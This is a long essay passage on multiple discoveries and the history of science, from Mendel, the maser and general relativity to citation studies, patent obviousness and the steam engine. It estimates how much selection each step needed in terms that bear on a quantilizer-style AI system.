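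The case shows that people in different cultures can independently discover the same very specific idea. But it is famous because the two dates match, so we can't use it to estimate how often such matches happen. Both men also had earlier work to build on. Johann Faulhaber had published formulas for sums of powers in 1631, and mathematicians in Greece, India and the Muslim world had studied such sums long before. Japanese mathematicians of the same period used infinite series to calculate areas, but they did not develop a general calculus like Newton's and Leibniz's.

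### Mendel's laws

Between 1856 and 1863 Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno in the Czech Republic), crossed varieties of pea that differed in a single trait. When he crossed plants from round seeds with plants from wrinkled ones, all the offspring had round seeds. He let these offspring self-fertilize and counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones in the next generation, a ratio of almost exactly three to one.

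Mendel explained the ratio by supposing that each plant carries two factors for seed shape and passes on one at random. A seed is wrinkled only if it gets the "wrinkled" factor from both parents, which happens one time in four (1/2 × 1/2). The idea also explained how a trait can vanish for a generation and then return. Mendel published it in 1866 in the journal of the local natural history society, which reached well over a hundred libraries and institutions. But hardly anyone took up his explanation until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak all published similar results within a few months.

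Mendel's results therefore went 34 years without being rediscovered. If the discovery rate was constant, the best estimate from this single wait is about 3% a year. The estimate is very uncertain, because a 34-year wait would not be surprising at any rate between roughly 0.07% and 11% a year. A constant rate of 3% would make three people very unlikely to succeed in the same year, so the rate had probably risen by 1900.

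Such a rise has a good explanation. In the 1870s and 1880s, biologists with better microscopes saw that fertilization joins one nucleus from each parent and that dividing cells distribute their chromosomes in a regular way. They could then connect Mendel's paired factors with something they had seen. More biologists were also asking whether traits change in jumps or blend gradually, which gave them a reason to count offspring with distinct traits.

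The evidence from 1900 is weaker than it looks, though, because the three discoverers were not fully independent. Correns had read Mendel's paper by 1896, and he hurried his own into print after receiving one from de Vries. Historians suspect that de Vries also read Mendel before he had worked out the full explanation, and they doubt that Tschermak understood that explanation. William Spillman, an American wheat breeder, is a better example of independence because he reported regular proportions in his crosses in 1901 without having heard of Mendel.

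Darwin had similar evidence long before that. In an 1868 book he described crossing two forms of snapdragon, one with ordinary flowers and one with unusually symmetrical ones. All the offspring had ordinary flowers, and in the next generation he counted 88 ordinary plants, 37 symmetrical ones and two in between. This is roughly the ratio Mendel found, but Darwin did not look for a numerical rule. Other naturalists could easily have done the experiment, but very few thought the numbers were worth explaining.

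Mendel's case also shows that the time before a second discovery can be very different from the delay there would have been without the first discoverer. If Mendel had never lived, biology before 1900 would have been almost the same, because almost nobody used his paper. The later discoverers might have taken a little longer to understand their own results.

### Papers that other scientists ignored

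In 2004 the citation researcher Anthony van Raan gave the name "sleeping beauties" to papers that attract little attention for years and then become widely cited. One example is a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which argued that quantum mechanics must be incomplete because it implies that measuring one particle can immediately settle the result of a measurement on a distant one. The paper received relatively few citations for decades. Citations rose sharply in the 1990s, when physicists began to use pairs of particles linked in this way in research on quantum computing and communication.

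Whitty gives an example of a longer gap from the mathematics of permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem that sorts certain groups of permutations into a few types. Most of the theorem was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870, but mathematicians had overlooked it. By 1979 they had nearly completed a catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite groups, and the theorem let them apply that catalogue to many open problems. Whitty quotes the mathematician Peter Cameron, who thinks the theorem was probably neglected because it had not been of much use before then.

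The theorem was missing from working mathematics for 109 years, and then two people proved it in the same year because people had come to need the result. The proof had not become easier, since Jordan had managed most of it a century earlier. A low discovery rate can therefore simply mean that nobody has a use for an idea yet, in which case a long wait may do very little harm.

### The maser

The maser amplifies microwaves, and the laser amplifies light. Both rely on stimulated emission, which Einstein described in 1916 and 1917. When a wave of the right frequency passes an atom or molecule that holds extra energy, the atom or molecule can release that energy into the wave and strengthen it. Those without the extra energy absorb the wave instead. An amplifier therefore has to keep more atoms or molecules in the high-energy state than in the low-energy one, which is the opposite of the normal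 situation.

Experiments in the 1920s confirmed stimulated emission, according to the scientific society Optica, and in 1939 the Soviet physicist Valentin Fabrikant proposed using it to amplify light but did not pursue the idea. Science News' *Inventing the Light Fantastic* reports that several physicists considered the idea during those two decades but did not know how to put it into practice. In 1951 the American physicist Charles Townes designed a device that separates high-energy ammonia molecules from the rest and sends them into a metal chamber, where their emissions build up. He and his student James Gordon had it working by 1954.

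Much of the wait seems to have been unnecessary. Whinnery's *Interactions Between the Science and Technology of Lasers* argues that the technology of the 1930s was good enough for some lasers, including the relatively simple helium-neon laser. In Cowen's interview *Laser pioneer reflects on making Einstein's idea real*, Townes agreed that people could have developed both the maser and the laser much earlier. Townes had worked on radar during the Second World War and wanted a stronger source of microwaves for studying molecules, and colleagues at Columbia University already knew how to separate molecules by energy. Few of the physicists who understood stimulated emission in the 1930s had this equipment, technique and motive together.

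According to IEEE Spectrum's *Maser Man Charles Townes Dead At 99*, Townes sketched the maser's basic design in 15 minutes on a park bench, after struggling for five years to produce very short radio waves. Leading scientists told him his theory was wrong, and the Nobel laureate I. I. Rabi and others at Columbia said he was wasting his time. Townes told Cowen he was not sure he would have taken the risk without a permanent post. In a history by Nokia, which now owns the laboratory where his collaborator Arthur Schawlow worked, Townes recalls that he worked on the maser in peace for three years and that, as far as he knew, nobody else was trying to build one.

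Other people were close to inventing the maser. Joseph Weber, an American engineer, described amplification by stimulated emission at a conference in 1952. Nikolai Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov developed the theory of the maser in Moscow, published it in 1954, and shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics with Townes. Without Townes, the maser would probably have arrived only a few years later, even though it had been possible in principle for a long time.

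Once the maser worked, discoveries of related devices soon came faster. Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia who had talked with Townes, had a laser design notarized in November 1957. Townes and Schawlow published theirs in 1958, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960. In 1962 four American groups announced gallium arsenide semiconductor lasers. Whinnery suggests a psychological reason for the earlier delay. Radio engineers had found every move to higher frequencies difficult, so most researchers assumed that amplifying light would be harder than amplifying microwaves. Many lasers turned out to be simpler than most masers.

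### How often useful inventions come late

The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, collects inventions that seem to have come much later than they could have, such as the bicycle and the cotton gin. Its post *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* warns that a delay needs explaining only if it was abnormally long. Often a closer look shows that a necessary earlier step was missing. Nobody built an aeroplane in 1850, for example, because engines were too heavy for the power they produced.

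Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Brian Potter tried to check this more systematically by asking Claude, an AI model, whether people could have made a wide range of inventions earlier. He found that most could not have come much sooner. Engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880, which put the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew about 15 years later, in 1903. An average wait of 15 years would mean a discovery rate of around 7% a year, much higher than the 2% to 3% for ordinary research projects.

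This supports the argument from history for useful machines, where the demand is obvious and many people try. But the study can only include inventions that somebody eventually made. It leaves out any device that was possible in 1900 and that nobody has yet thought of, and such a device would have a very long wait. The earliest feasible date is also a judgement made in hindsight, with help from an AI model. A judge who is too quick to call a necessary step "missing" will set that date too late and make the wait look shorter.

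### General relativity

General relativity is the hardest case for the argument because it seems at first to be a multiple discovery. Einstein presented its final equations in Berlin on 25 November 1915, five days after the mathematician David Hilbert presented a paper on the same subject in Göttingen.

The theory treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. In modern notation its central equation is:

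R_μν − ½ g_μν R = κ T_μν

The left side describes how spacetime curves at a point, the right side describes the matter and energy there, and κ is a constant. Hilbert derived his equations by taking R, the simplest measure of curvature, adding a term for matter, and requiring that the total over all of spacetime not change when the curvature varies slightly. The left side of the equation follows from that requirement, and physicists still use the method.

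Hilbert's priority is doubtful even on the narrow question of who had the equations first. Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel (1997), in *Belated Decision in the Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute*, examined printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper dated 6 December 1915. The proofs do not contain the equations in their explicit final form, and they include four extra conditions that restrict which coordinates a physicist may use. The version Hilbert published in March 1916 contains the equations and cites Einstein's November papers. Someone had cut a piece out of one page of the proofs, and a few writers argue that the missing piece contained the equations.

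How much Hilbert depended on Einstein matters more for the delay. Einstein had realized in 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel gravity, and by 1912 he had concluded that gravity must be a property of the geometry of spacetime. He spent the next three years looking for the right equations, at first with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. In the summer of 1915 he lectured on the unfinished theory at Göttingen, and Hilbert attended. Hilbert took from him the idea that geometry describes gravity and the requirement that the laws hold in any coordinates. The two men exchanged letters throughout November. Hilbert never claimed the theory for himself. He reportedly said that Einstein had done the work, although any boy in Göttingen understood four-dimensional geometry better than Einstein did.

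So the likely delay depends on when Einstein stopped work. If he had stopped in early November 1915, Hilbert or someone else in Göttingen would probably have finished general relativity within months. If he had stopped in 1906, Hilbert would have had no Einstein lectures to attend. The physicist Kip Thorne, in *Black Holes and Time Warps* (1994), credits Hilbert with discovering the last mathematical steps almost simultaneously, but thinks that without Einstein the laws of general relativity might not have been found for several decades. Leopold Infeld, who worked with Einstein in the 1930s, recalled that Einstein thought other people would soon have found special relativity, his 1905 theory of space, time and motion, but did not think so of general relativity.

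These are expert guesses, and people who learned the theory by Einstein's route may find it hard to imagine another. At least two other routes existed. Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity in 1912 and improved it in 1913. It was simpler than Einstein's, but it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and predicted that gravity does not bend light. Observations would have shown that something was missing. The second route came from particle physics. From the 1950s onwards, physicists showed that if a certain kind of particle carries gravity, consistency requires it to obey Einstein's equations. They already knew those equations, so it isn't clear how soon they would have reached them otherwise. Some researchers now hope to investigate such questions with AI models trained only on texts from before a discovery.

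A wait of 30 to 50 years corresponds to a discovery rate of 2% to 3% a year, the rate Clancy assigns to an ordinary research project. Few people were working on the problem, which may explain why the rate seems low for one of the most admired theories in physics. Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every observation, and Max Planck reportedly advised Einstein to leave the subject alone. The importance of general relativity became obvious only after Einstein had produced it.

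### Which discoveries have many potential finders

When researchers have agreed on a question and have the tools to answer it, many of them could usually make the discovery. The radiation belt, the semiconductor laser and the protein structures are examples. New steps can also make a discovery possible for many researchers, as the maser did for the laser.

Clancy considers ideas most likely to be missed when few people recognize their importance in advance. Mendel's laws and the maser before 1951 fit this description. Results that depend on a local school, such as the solution to the problem that Diaconis could not solve for 20 years, are also easily missed. General relativity needed somebody to reopen a question that most physicists considered settled. Some of these discoveries were major, so premise 2 of the argument from history, that major discoveries were within reach of many people,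 is not always true.

But a long wait does not prove that a step needed strong selection. Like the share of multiples, the discovery rate depends on both how many people are trying and each person's chance of success. Few people were looking for Mendel's laws, and the step may have been modest, because Darwin did much the same experiment and missed only the significance of the numbers. For general relativity, too few people were working on relativistic theories of gravity before 1915 to show how rare Einstein's insight was.

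## Measuring how exceptional the discoverers were

A multiple shows that a discovery did not need a unique mind. But premise 3 of the argument from history, that each step needed only modest selection, fails if the discoverers were all far abler than their colleagues. The bits of selection depend on what fraction of the possible discoverers succeeded. The actual discoverers are fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to decide who else counts as a possible discoverer.

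### Choosing the pool

Suppose three people solve a problem. If 20 people were working on it, about one in seven succeeded, which is 2.7 bits. If the pool is instead a whole field of 10,000 researchers, one in 3,333 succeeded, which is 11.7 bits. The last column of the table applies these fractions to a quantilizer with q = 0.01. It assumes that the base distribution matches the pool and that the score ranks every solution above every failure.

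| Pool | People | Solvers | Bits | Chance that the quantilizer finds a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone working on the problem | 20 | 3 | 2.7 | 100% |
| Everyone with the training and equipment to try | 500 | 3 | 7.4 | 60% |
| The whole field | 10,000 | 3 | 11.7 | 3% |

The largest pool gives 9 more bits than the smallest because only one researcher in 500 was working on the problem. An AI system doesn't need those 9 bits if a developer gives it the problem, but it needs some or all of them if it has to find the problem itself. Choosing the question can be the hard part, as it seems to have been for Mendel's laws.

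However, 9 bits probably overstates how hard it is to choose well, because researchers spread out over many problems and almost any particular choice is rare. If the 10,000 researchers divide evenly among 500 problems, choosing any particular one takes 9 bits, even if it is dull. A fair measure counts every choice at least as good as the one the discoverer made. If 50 of the 500 problems would have led to something equally important, choosing a good one takes only log2(10), or 3.3 bits, and the whole discovery takes about 6 bits. Nobody knows how many equally good problems a field has at any time.

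The large pool also includes 9,980 people who never tried. If they were as capable as the 20 who did, about 1,500 of them would have solved the problem had they all tried, and 2.7 bits would be the right figure for the whole field. The small pool can understate how exceptional the discoverers were, because the people who take on a hard problem may already be the most capable in the field. Merton saw that historians would need to know how many scientists "of what degrees of competence" a problem requires. Without that information, 2.7 and 11.7 bits are better treated as a range than as rival estimates.

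Counting people also leaves out how many ideas each person tried. If the 20 researchers tried 100 approaches each and three of the 2,000 worked, the selection per approach is 9.4 bits. This figure is more relevant to a system that proposes single ideas, while the per-person figure suits one that carries out whole projects, including their trial and error.

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) draws on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. Almost all of them stressed finding problems as well as solving them, and they thought a sense of which problems were fundamental mattered most. One recalled learning that an unimportant experiment was just as hard as an important one, and often harder. If he was right, a scientist with better taste could make more important discoveries without being any better at solving problems.

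The laureates typically said they had acquired this taste during their training. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked as young scientists under other Nobel Prize winners. Six universities awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of those earned by future laureates. Their graduates were therefore about eight times as likely to win the prize as other graduates, so picking a future laureate from among them would take about 3 fewer bits of selection than from among the others.

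If good taste can be taught, ordinary researchers can learn it in training, which would support the argument from history. But these universities also attracted the most promising students, so we can't tell from the figures how much was due to teaching and how much to admission. The interviews have a similar weakness, since they leave out scientists who chose problems just as carefully and never won a prize.

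### Kelvin and thirty other scientists

Merton thought that great scientists were still important despite multiples. He found that the British physicist Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 multiples, and that it took 30 other men to contribute what Kelvin did alone. He said that Galileo, Newton, Faraday, Gauss and most Nobel laureates were also involved in many multiples.

Merton's view that a genius is equivalent to many lesser scientists keeps part of two older theories, and he used it to reject the choice between them. One theory credits all basic advances to geniuses, and the other holds that geniuses are dispensable because history would have gone much the same way without them.

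Both can be partly right. Suppose a capable physicist had a one in 30 chance of making any particular one of Kelvin's discoveries. Each discovery would then take about 5 bits of selection, which a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could easily provide, but the same physicist would have practically no chance of making all 32. Kelvin's career is therefore evidence that he was exceptional, even though each multiple is evidence that the discovery did not require someone like him. Merton's finding is compatible with Premise 3, which is about single steps.

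The count is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Kelvin published more than 600 papers. If one in 20 had a counterpart elsewhere, he would have had about 30 multiples through output alone. His co-discoverers were also not a sample of ordinary physicists. Rudolf Clausius, one of the best known, stated the second law of thermodynamics in 1850, a year before Kelvin did. If many of the 30 co-discoverers were as good as Clausius, few people could have matched even one of Kelvin's discoveries.

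One scientist with 30 ideas may also be more useful than 30 scientists with one idea each. Merton argues that ideas take on a structure sooner when they are concentrated in one person or group. In his example, other people had reached many of Sigmund Freud's ideas, but it took Freud to focus psychologists' attention on them as a whole.

### The Ortega hypothesis

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset made a stronger claim for ordinary scientists in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), writing that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (translation printed in The Spectator, 1972). The claim that great advances rest on the work of many minor scientists is now called the Ortega hypothesis. The rival Newton hypothesis is named after Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

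In *The Ortega Hypothesis*, Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole (1972) tested the claim that average scientists provide the foundation for major discoveries, using American physicists as their sample. They reasoned that papers cite the work they use, so if the claim were true, average scientists' papers should appear often in the reference lists of important work. Instead, physicists with highly cited papers mostly cited other highly cited scientists, and even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. The Coles concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries build. Similar studies of sociology and criminology gave the same result. The Spectator reported that the Coles had "demolished" Ortega's idea, and their findings led to proposals to reduce the size of science.

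Much larger citation databases later let researchers repeat the test across science. In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) examined all the articles and conference papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences, along with the papers they cited. Under the Ortega hypothesis, highly cited and less-cited papers should rely equally on papers of medium impact. Under the Newton hypothesis, highly cited papers should cite earlier highly cited work more often than medium-cited papers do. They found the Newton pattern in every field.

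*Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (2023) also concludes that the evidence favours the Newton hypothesis, but adds that nobody seems to have tested it directly while new research was under way. The blog Nintil states the hypothesis more bluntly, saying most science does not matter and a small elite today contributes to the work of a small elite in the future.

Bornmann and colleagues' comparison can't support the blunt version. If 40% of the references in top papers went to highly cited work, compared with 25% in medium papers, the Newton hypothesis would pass the test, yet most of the references in top papers would still go to less prominent work. The comparison shows that top papers rely on earlier top papers more than other papers do, but not that they could do without less prominent work.

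Reference lists also leave out much of what scientists use. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, two critics of citation analysis, read 15 papers on the history of genetics and found that the papers cited only about 30% of the influences detectable in their text. If authors are more likely to omit routine methods, measurements and checks than famous results, citation counts will understate what ordinary scientists contribute. The Coles' method also can't detect contributions that reach a major discovery indirectly. For example, a top paper may cite one famous review that summarizes hundreds of minor studies.

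Fame can distort the counts as well, because well-known scientists tend to get most of the credit when they collaborate with unknown colleagues or share a multiple with one. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who already have much receive more. In a survey he cites, psychologists chose between 15% and 23% of the articles they read based on who had written them. He also describes a manuscript by Lord Rayleigh that lost its author's name. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. A small group could therefore dominate reference lists partly because other scientists notice its papers first.

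The sociologists Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin suggested a third possibility, that chance could explain which scientists contribute to progress. They called it the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, after the biblical passage about time and chance. If they are right, scientists of equal ability could end up with very different records, and the few whose work others built on would simply have been lucky.

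These objections weaken the case against Ortega without showing that he was right. For the argument from history, the studies are evidence against the idea that major work visibly builds mostly on average scientists' papers. They are less relevant to premise 3, because they measure whose work other people used and can't show whether someone else could have done that work.

### Differences that last a career

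If luck alone explained scientific success, a scientist's past papers would not help predict the influence of later ones. Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), using the publication records of thousands of physicists and of scientists in other fields. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any paper in the sequence, from the first to the last. Scientists tend to have their biggest success early because they publish more papers then.

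They then modelled the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years as:

c = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the paper, which every scientist draws from the same distribution, and Q is specific to the scientist. If two scientists have Q values of 2 and 6 and both draw a p of 5, their papers receive 10 and 30 citations. Sinatra and colleagues found that Q stays roughly constant throughout a career, so they could estimate it from early papers and predict the later record. Q differed between scientists, though less than luck varied between papers.

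Even a modest difference in Q greatly changes the chance of a rare success. In the model, the logarithm of luck is normally distributed. Suppose its standard deviation is one, and each paper by a typical scientist has a one in 1,000 chance of being extremely influential. For a scientist with twice the Q, the chance would be about one in 120, roughly eight times as high. A discovery by the second scientist would therefore take about 3 fewer bits of selection than one by the first.

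The Poisson model of multiples could not distinguish a group of equals from one with a few outstanding members, but the evidence on Q suggests an unequal group. The inequality may not be one of talent, because Q could also reflect a scientist's field, laboratory or training. Fame that builds up over a career is a less likely explanation. If it mattered greatly, scientists' later papers should do better than their early ones, but their most successful paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence.

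Another way to measure how exceptional leading scientists are is to see how their colleagues' work changes after they die. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examines 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The drop was largest for co-authors who worked on similar topics, which suggests that they lost the star's ideas and not just access to money or equipment.

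In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 stars who died early with similar fields whose stars survived. After a star died, the star's collaborators published much less in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive.

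The second study supports a broad version of premise 2, that important work is within reach of many people. Capable scientists outside these fields could do influential work in them and had chosen not to, so the number of people working on a topic can understate the number who could contribute. But the newcomers took the fields in new directions, so their success doesn't show that they would have made the star's discoveries.

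The timing of the deaths also limits both studies. The scientists were already stars when they died, so their colleagues could build on everything they had published. As with Einstein and general relativity, the effect of removing someone depends heavily on whether the main ideas are already available. A star's death late in a career is evidence of how replaceable that scientist's next paper was, but much weaker evidence about the work that made the scientist famous.

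### What makes inventors reach the same idea

Two inventors can also come up with similar inventions without either being exceptional if they have the same training and learn the same things at the same time. Kang and Bekkers studied mobile phone engineers and tried to separate two ways this could happen. Firms might produce similar inventions because they receive the same information about what a new standard needs, or because their engineers meet and talk.

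3GPP, which writes the standards, circulates documents and minutes to all its members after each meeting. Every firm therefore gets the same list of technical challenges, but only the engineers who attend can discuss them in person. Kang and Bekkers covered 77 meetings of one working group between 1999 and 2010, with 939 participants from 53 firms. Most such engineers had studied the same few subjects, so differences in education were unlikely to explain much.

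They first used a language model to score how similar the claims of two patents were, with a maximum score of 1. Across nearly 64 million pairs, the average score was about 0.61. Pairs filed after the same meeting scored 0.001 to 0.003 higher, and pairs whose inventors had both attended it scored 0.018 to 0.023 higher. Meeting in person had a much larger effect than shared documents, but it was only about a fifth to a quarter of the normal variation between pairs. The fivefold increase in similar inventions that Kang and Bekkers report is hard to reconcile with these figures, because the score measures how alike two patents are, not how often inventors duplicate each other.

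In a stricter second test, Kang and Bekkers counted a pair of patents as identical if an examiner had cited one as grounds for rejecting the other. Only about one pair in 10,000 qualified. Filing after the same meeting added about one more pair per 10,000, roughly doubling the rate, and attending it together added one or two more. But engineers at the same meeting may have been working on the same part of the standard anyway. Kang and Bekkers also could not see conversations between meetings or rule out theft, although they think theft was rare.

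The results affect which pool to use. If three inventors who attended a meeting of 50 engineers produce the same invention, a pool of 50 gives about 4 bits of selection. A pool of 10,000 engineers across the industry gives 11.7 bits, but most of those engineers never heard the discussion. The smaller pool is right for measuring how hard the step was for someone who had the information.

### Ordinary skill in patent law

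US courts have faced a version of this question for a century. An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary practitioner with normal training who knows the relevant published work. When several people make the same invention at about the same time, a challenger can argue that ordinary skill was enough to produce it.

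IPWatchdog's *Simultaneous Invention as Secondary Evidence of Obviousness* traces this argument to a 1925 Supreme Court case, *Concrete Appliances v. Gomery*. The patent covered equipment that used gravity to carry wet concrete from a high central point to different parts of a building site. Within a short time, several other groups had applied for patents on similar combinations of chutes. The court considered this persuasive evidence that the invention was a product of "ordinary mechanical or engineering skill and not of inventive genius".

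Later courts have been more cautious. In 1984 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, pointed out that US law provided for interference proceedings, which decided who had invented something first. Congress would have had no reason to create them if every invention made twice were obvious. In *Ecolochem v. Southern California Edison* (2000) the same court held that near-simultaneous invention by "equally talented inventors" may or may not indicate obviousness, depending on the circumstances. Equally talented inventors could all be far above ordinary skill, so their reaching the same invention would not by itself show that someone of ordinary skill could have made it.

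Simultaneous invention is stronger evidence when the technology is predictable. In *Geo. M. Martin v. Alliance Machine Systems* (2010) the court rejected a patent on a machine for separating stacked sheets. Other companies had installed or sold similar machines five and three years before the patented one, and another appeared about a year after it. The court treated the later machine as a simultaneous invention and as strong evidence of the ordinary level of skill.

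The dispute over CRISPR-Cas9 shows how the argument applies to a major discovery. Bacteria use CRISPR-Cas9 to cut the DNA of invading viruses, and scientists can direct it to a chosen stretch of DNA with a matching piece of RNA. In August 2012 a team that included Jennifer Doudna at the University of California and Emmanuelle Charpentier published a paper showing that the isolated parts could cut chosen DNA outside a cell. The system's value for medicine depended on whether it would also work in eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants, animals and people. In early 2013 researchers at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts reported using it in human cells.

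Both sides applied for patents. The University of California argued that the move to eukaryotic cells was obvious once its paper was out, because six research groups had made it independently within months. The patent office's appeal board disagreed, and the Federal Circuit upheld its decision in 2018. According to IPWatchdog, the judges separated two things a person of ordinary skill would have needed: a motivation to try the step and a reasonable expectation that it would succeed. The six groups' work was strong evidence of the motivation but did not prove the expectation, because several teams can try the same experiment without any of them being confident that it will work.

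There were good reasons for doubt beforehand. Eukaryotic cells contain enzymes that cut up RNA and might have destroyed the guide. Earlier attempts to move other bacterial systems into eukaryotic cells had failed. Doudna said after the 2012 paper that "we weren't sure if CRISPR/Cas9 would work in eukaryotes".

The board then considered who had invented the eukaryotic version first. In February 2022 it decided in favour of the Broad Institute, partly because the California team had still been uncertain and had trouble with its early experiments. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit set aside that part of the ruling and sent the case back to the board. It held that inventors can have a complete idea of an invention without knowing that it will work, and that the board should have considered whether people with ordinary skill could have put the idea into practice using routine methods.

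That distinction matters for premise 3 because the legal test for obviousness is stricter than the argument from history requires. The argument needs a fair number of trained people to be willing and able to take the step, but they don't have to expect success. If ten laboratories tried to use CRISPR-Cas9 in eukaryotic cells in those months and six succeeded, the step took less than one bit of selection among them, even though it was not obvious in law. If 100 tried and six succeeded, it took about 4 bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could supply either amount, provided that its base distribution resembled the work of those laboratories. Some of them, such as George Church's at Harvard, were among the world's leading genetics laboratories, so the figure for an average biology laboratory would probably be higher.

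## Tracing a breakthrough back to its steps

The difficulty of a discovery depends on where the discoverer starts. Calculus was out of reach for a mathematician in 1500, but by the 1670s others had done enough of the work that at least two people could discover it. If the last step is always small, premise 3 holds even for the most famous breakthroughs. Kuhn's account of how science develops supports the premise for everyday research but makes it harder to defend for other research.

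### Normal science and revolutions

Kuhn thought most scientists spend their careers working within a paradigm. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used this word for an achievement, such as Newton's explanation of planetary motion, that a scientific community accepts as a model for further work. In normal science, researchers extend the paradigm by measuring the quantities it makes important, comparing its predictions with observations, and adapting it to new cases.

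Thomas Kuhn compared normal science to solving jigsaw and crossword puzzles. Researchers take a question from the accepted framework, can assume it has an answer, and know what kind of answer their colleagues will accept. People of ordinary ability can therefore contribute. The teams that raced to solve the same protein structures were doing normal science. Training in a paradigm rules out most bad options before researchers start choosing, so choosing among the rest takes fewer bits of selection.

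Kuhn, however, thought that revolutions differ in kind from normal science, because in a revolution scientists replace one paradigm with another that is incompatible with it. In Newton's physics, for example, mass never changes, whereas in Einstein's it can turn into energy. Kuhn thought that a new paradigm often comes to one person quite suddenly, and that this person is usually young or new to the field. If he was right, established researchers might almost never propose the idea that matters, and choosing more carefully among their proposals wouldn't help.

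But Kuhn also argued that revolutions depend on normal science, because only researchers with precise expectations can notice when something is wrong. He called such a failure of expectation an anomaly. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the theory predicted. He again suggested unseen matter, near the Sun, but astronomers searched for decades and found none.

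Le Verrier's method solved a puzzle in one case and left an anomaly in the other, and nobody in 1859 could have known which Mercury would turn out to be. Later measurements put Mercury's unexplained motion at 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso found that an early version of general relativity gave only 18. The final version, in November 1915, gave 43. Normal science had produced a very good test for a new theory of gravity, but 56 years passed without it producing the theory.

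The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin rejected Kuhn's sharp division between normal and revolutionary science. In *Human Understanding* (1972) he described the concepts of a science as a population that changes through variation and selection, as species do. Researchers propose many variations, and their colleagues keep a few. On this view, a revolution consists of many small changes. Toulmin also pointed out that the physicists who gave up Newton's theory for Einstein's could explain their reasons, which would be surprising if the two frameworks had no standards in common. Kuhn's own history of energy conservation, in which many people contributed pieces in no particular order, fits Toulmin's picture fairly well.

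In a 1969 postscript to his book, Kuhn moved closer to his critics, writing that a revolution need not be large and might affect a community of fewer than 25 people. But small revolutions support premise 3 only if they are also easy to make. Toulmin's theory concerns how a community changes its concepts and leaves open how many of its members could have proposed the successful variation.

The historian George Basalla made a similar case for technology in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). He argued that inventors always model a new device on something that already exists. Joseph Henry's electric motor of 1831 rocked back and forth like the beam of a steam engine, and barbed wire imitated thorny hedges. Basalla thought people believe in sudden leaps because they forget the earlier devices, turn inventors into heroes, and assume that an invention with large social effects must have been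 a large technical change.

### The steam engine

Lemley's histories of famous inventions fit Basalla's view. His account of the steam engine concentrates on Watt, but the sequence began about 75 years before Watt's work and continued after it:

| Contributor | What he added |
|---|---|
| Denis Papin, 1690 | A small model in which condensing steam let air pressure push a piston down |
| Thomas Savery, 1698 | A patented pump that used condensing steam to draw up water, without a piston |
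| Thomas Newcomen, 1712 | A full-sized engine, with a piston and a rocking beam, that pumped water out of mines |
| James Watt, 1765 | A separate condenser, which greatly reduced the amount of coal needed |
| John Wilkinson, 1774 | A boring machine that could make accurate cylinders |
| Richard Trevithick and Oliver Evans, around 1800 | High-pressure engines small enough to drive vehicles |

Watt's condenser is the best candidate for a single leap. Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and air pressure drove the piston down. But the spray also cooled the cylinder, so some of the next load of steam was wasted reheating it. Watt noticed this in the winter of 1763–64, while repairing a model Newcomen engine for the University of Glasgow. He measured its steam consumption and found that each stroke used several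 times as much steam as the cylinder could hold.

Watt thought of the solution on a Sunday walk in May 1765. If he connected the cylinder to a second vessel and kept that vessel cold, the steam would rush into it and condense there, so the cylinder could stay hot.

Engineers had put up with the waste for more than 50 years, which suggests that the idea was not easy. However, Lemley cites the historian David Miller, who found a very similar patent that opponents used against Watt. Miller took it as evidence that others were independently experimenting along the same lines. The step also looks smaller if we divide it into measuring the waste and finding a way to avoid it. Once Watt had measured the waste, he knew he needed a hot cylinder and a cold place to condense the steam, and putting these in separate vessels is a fairly natural answer. Much of the difficulty may have been in deciding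 to measure the steam.

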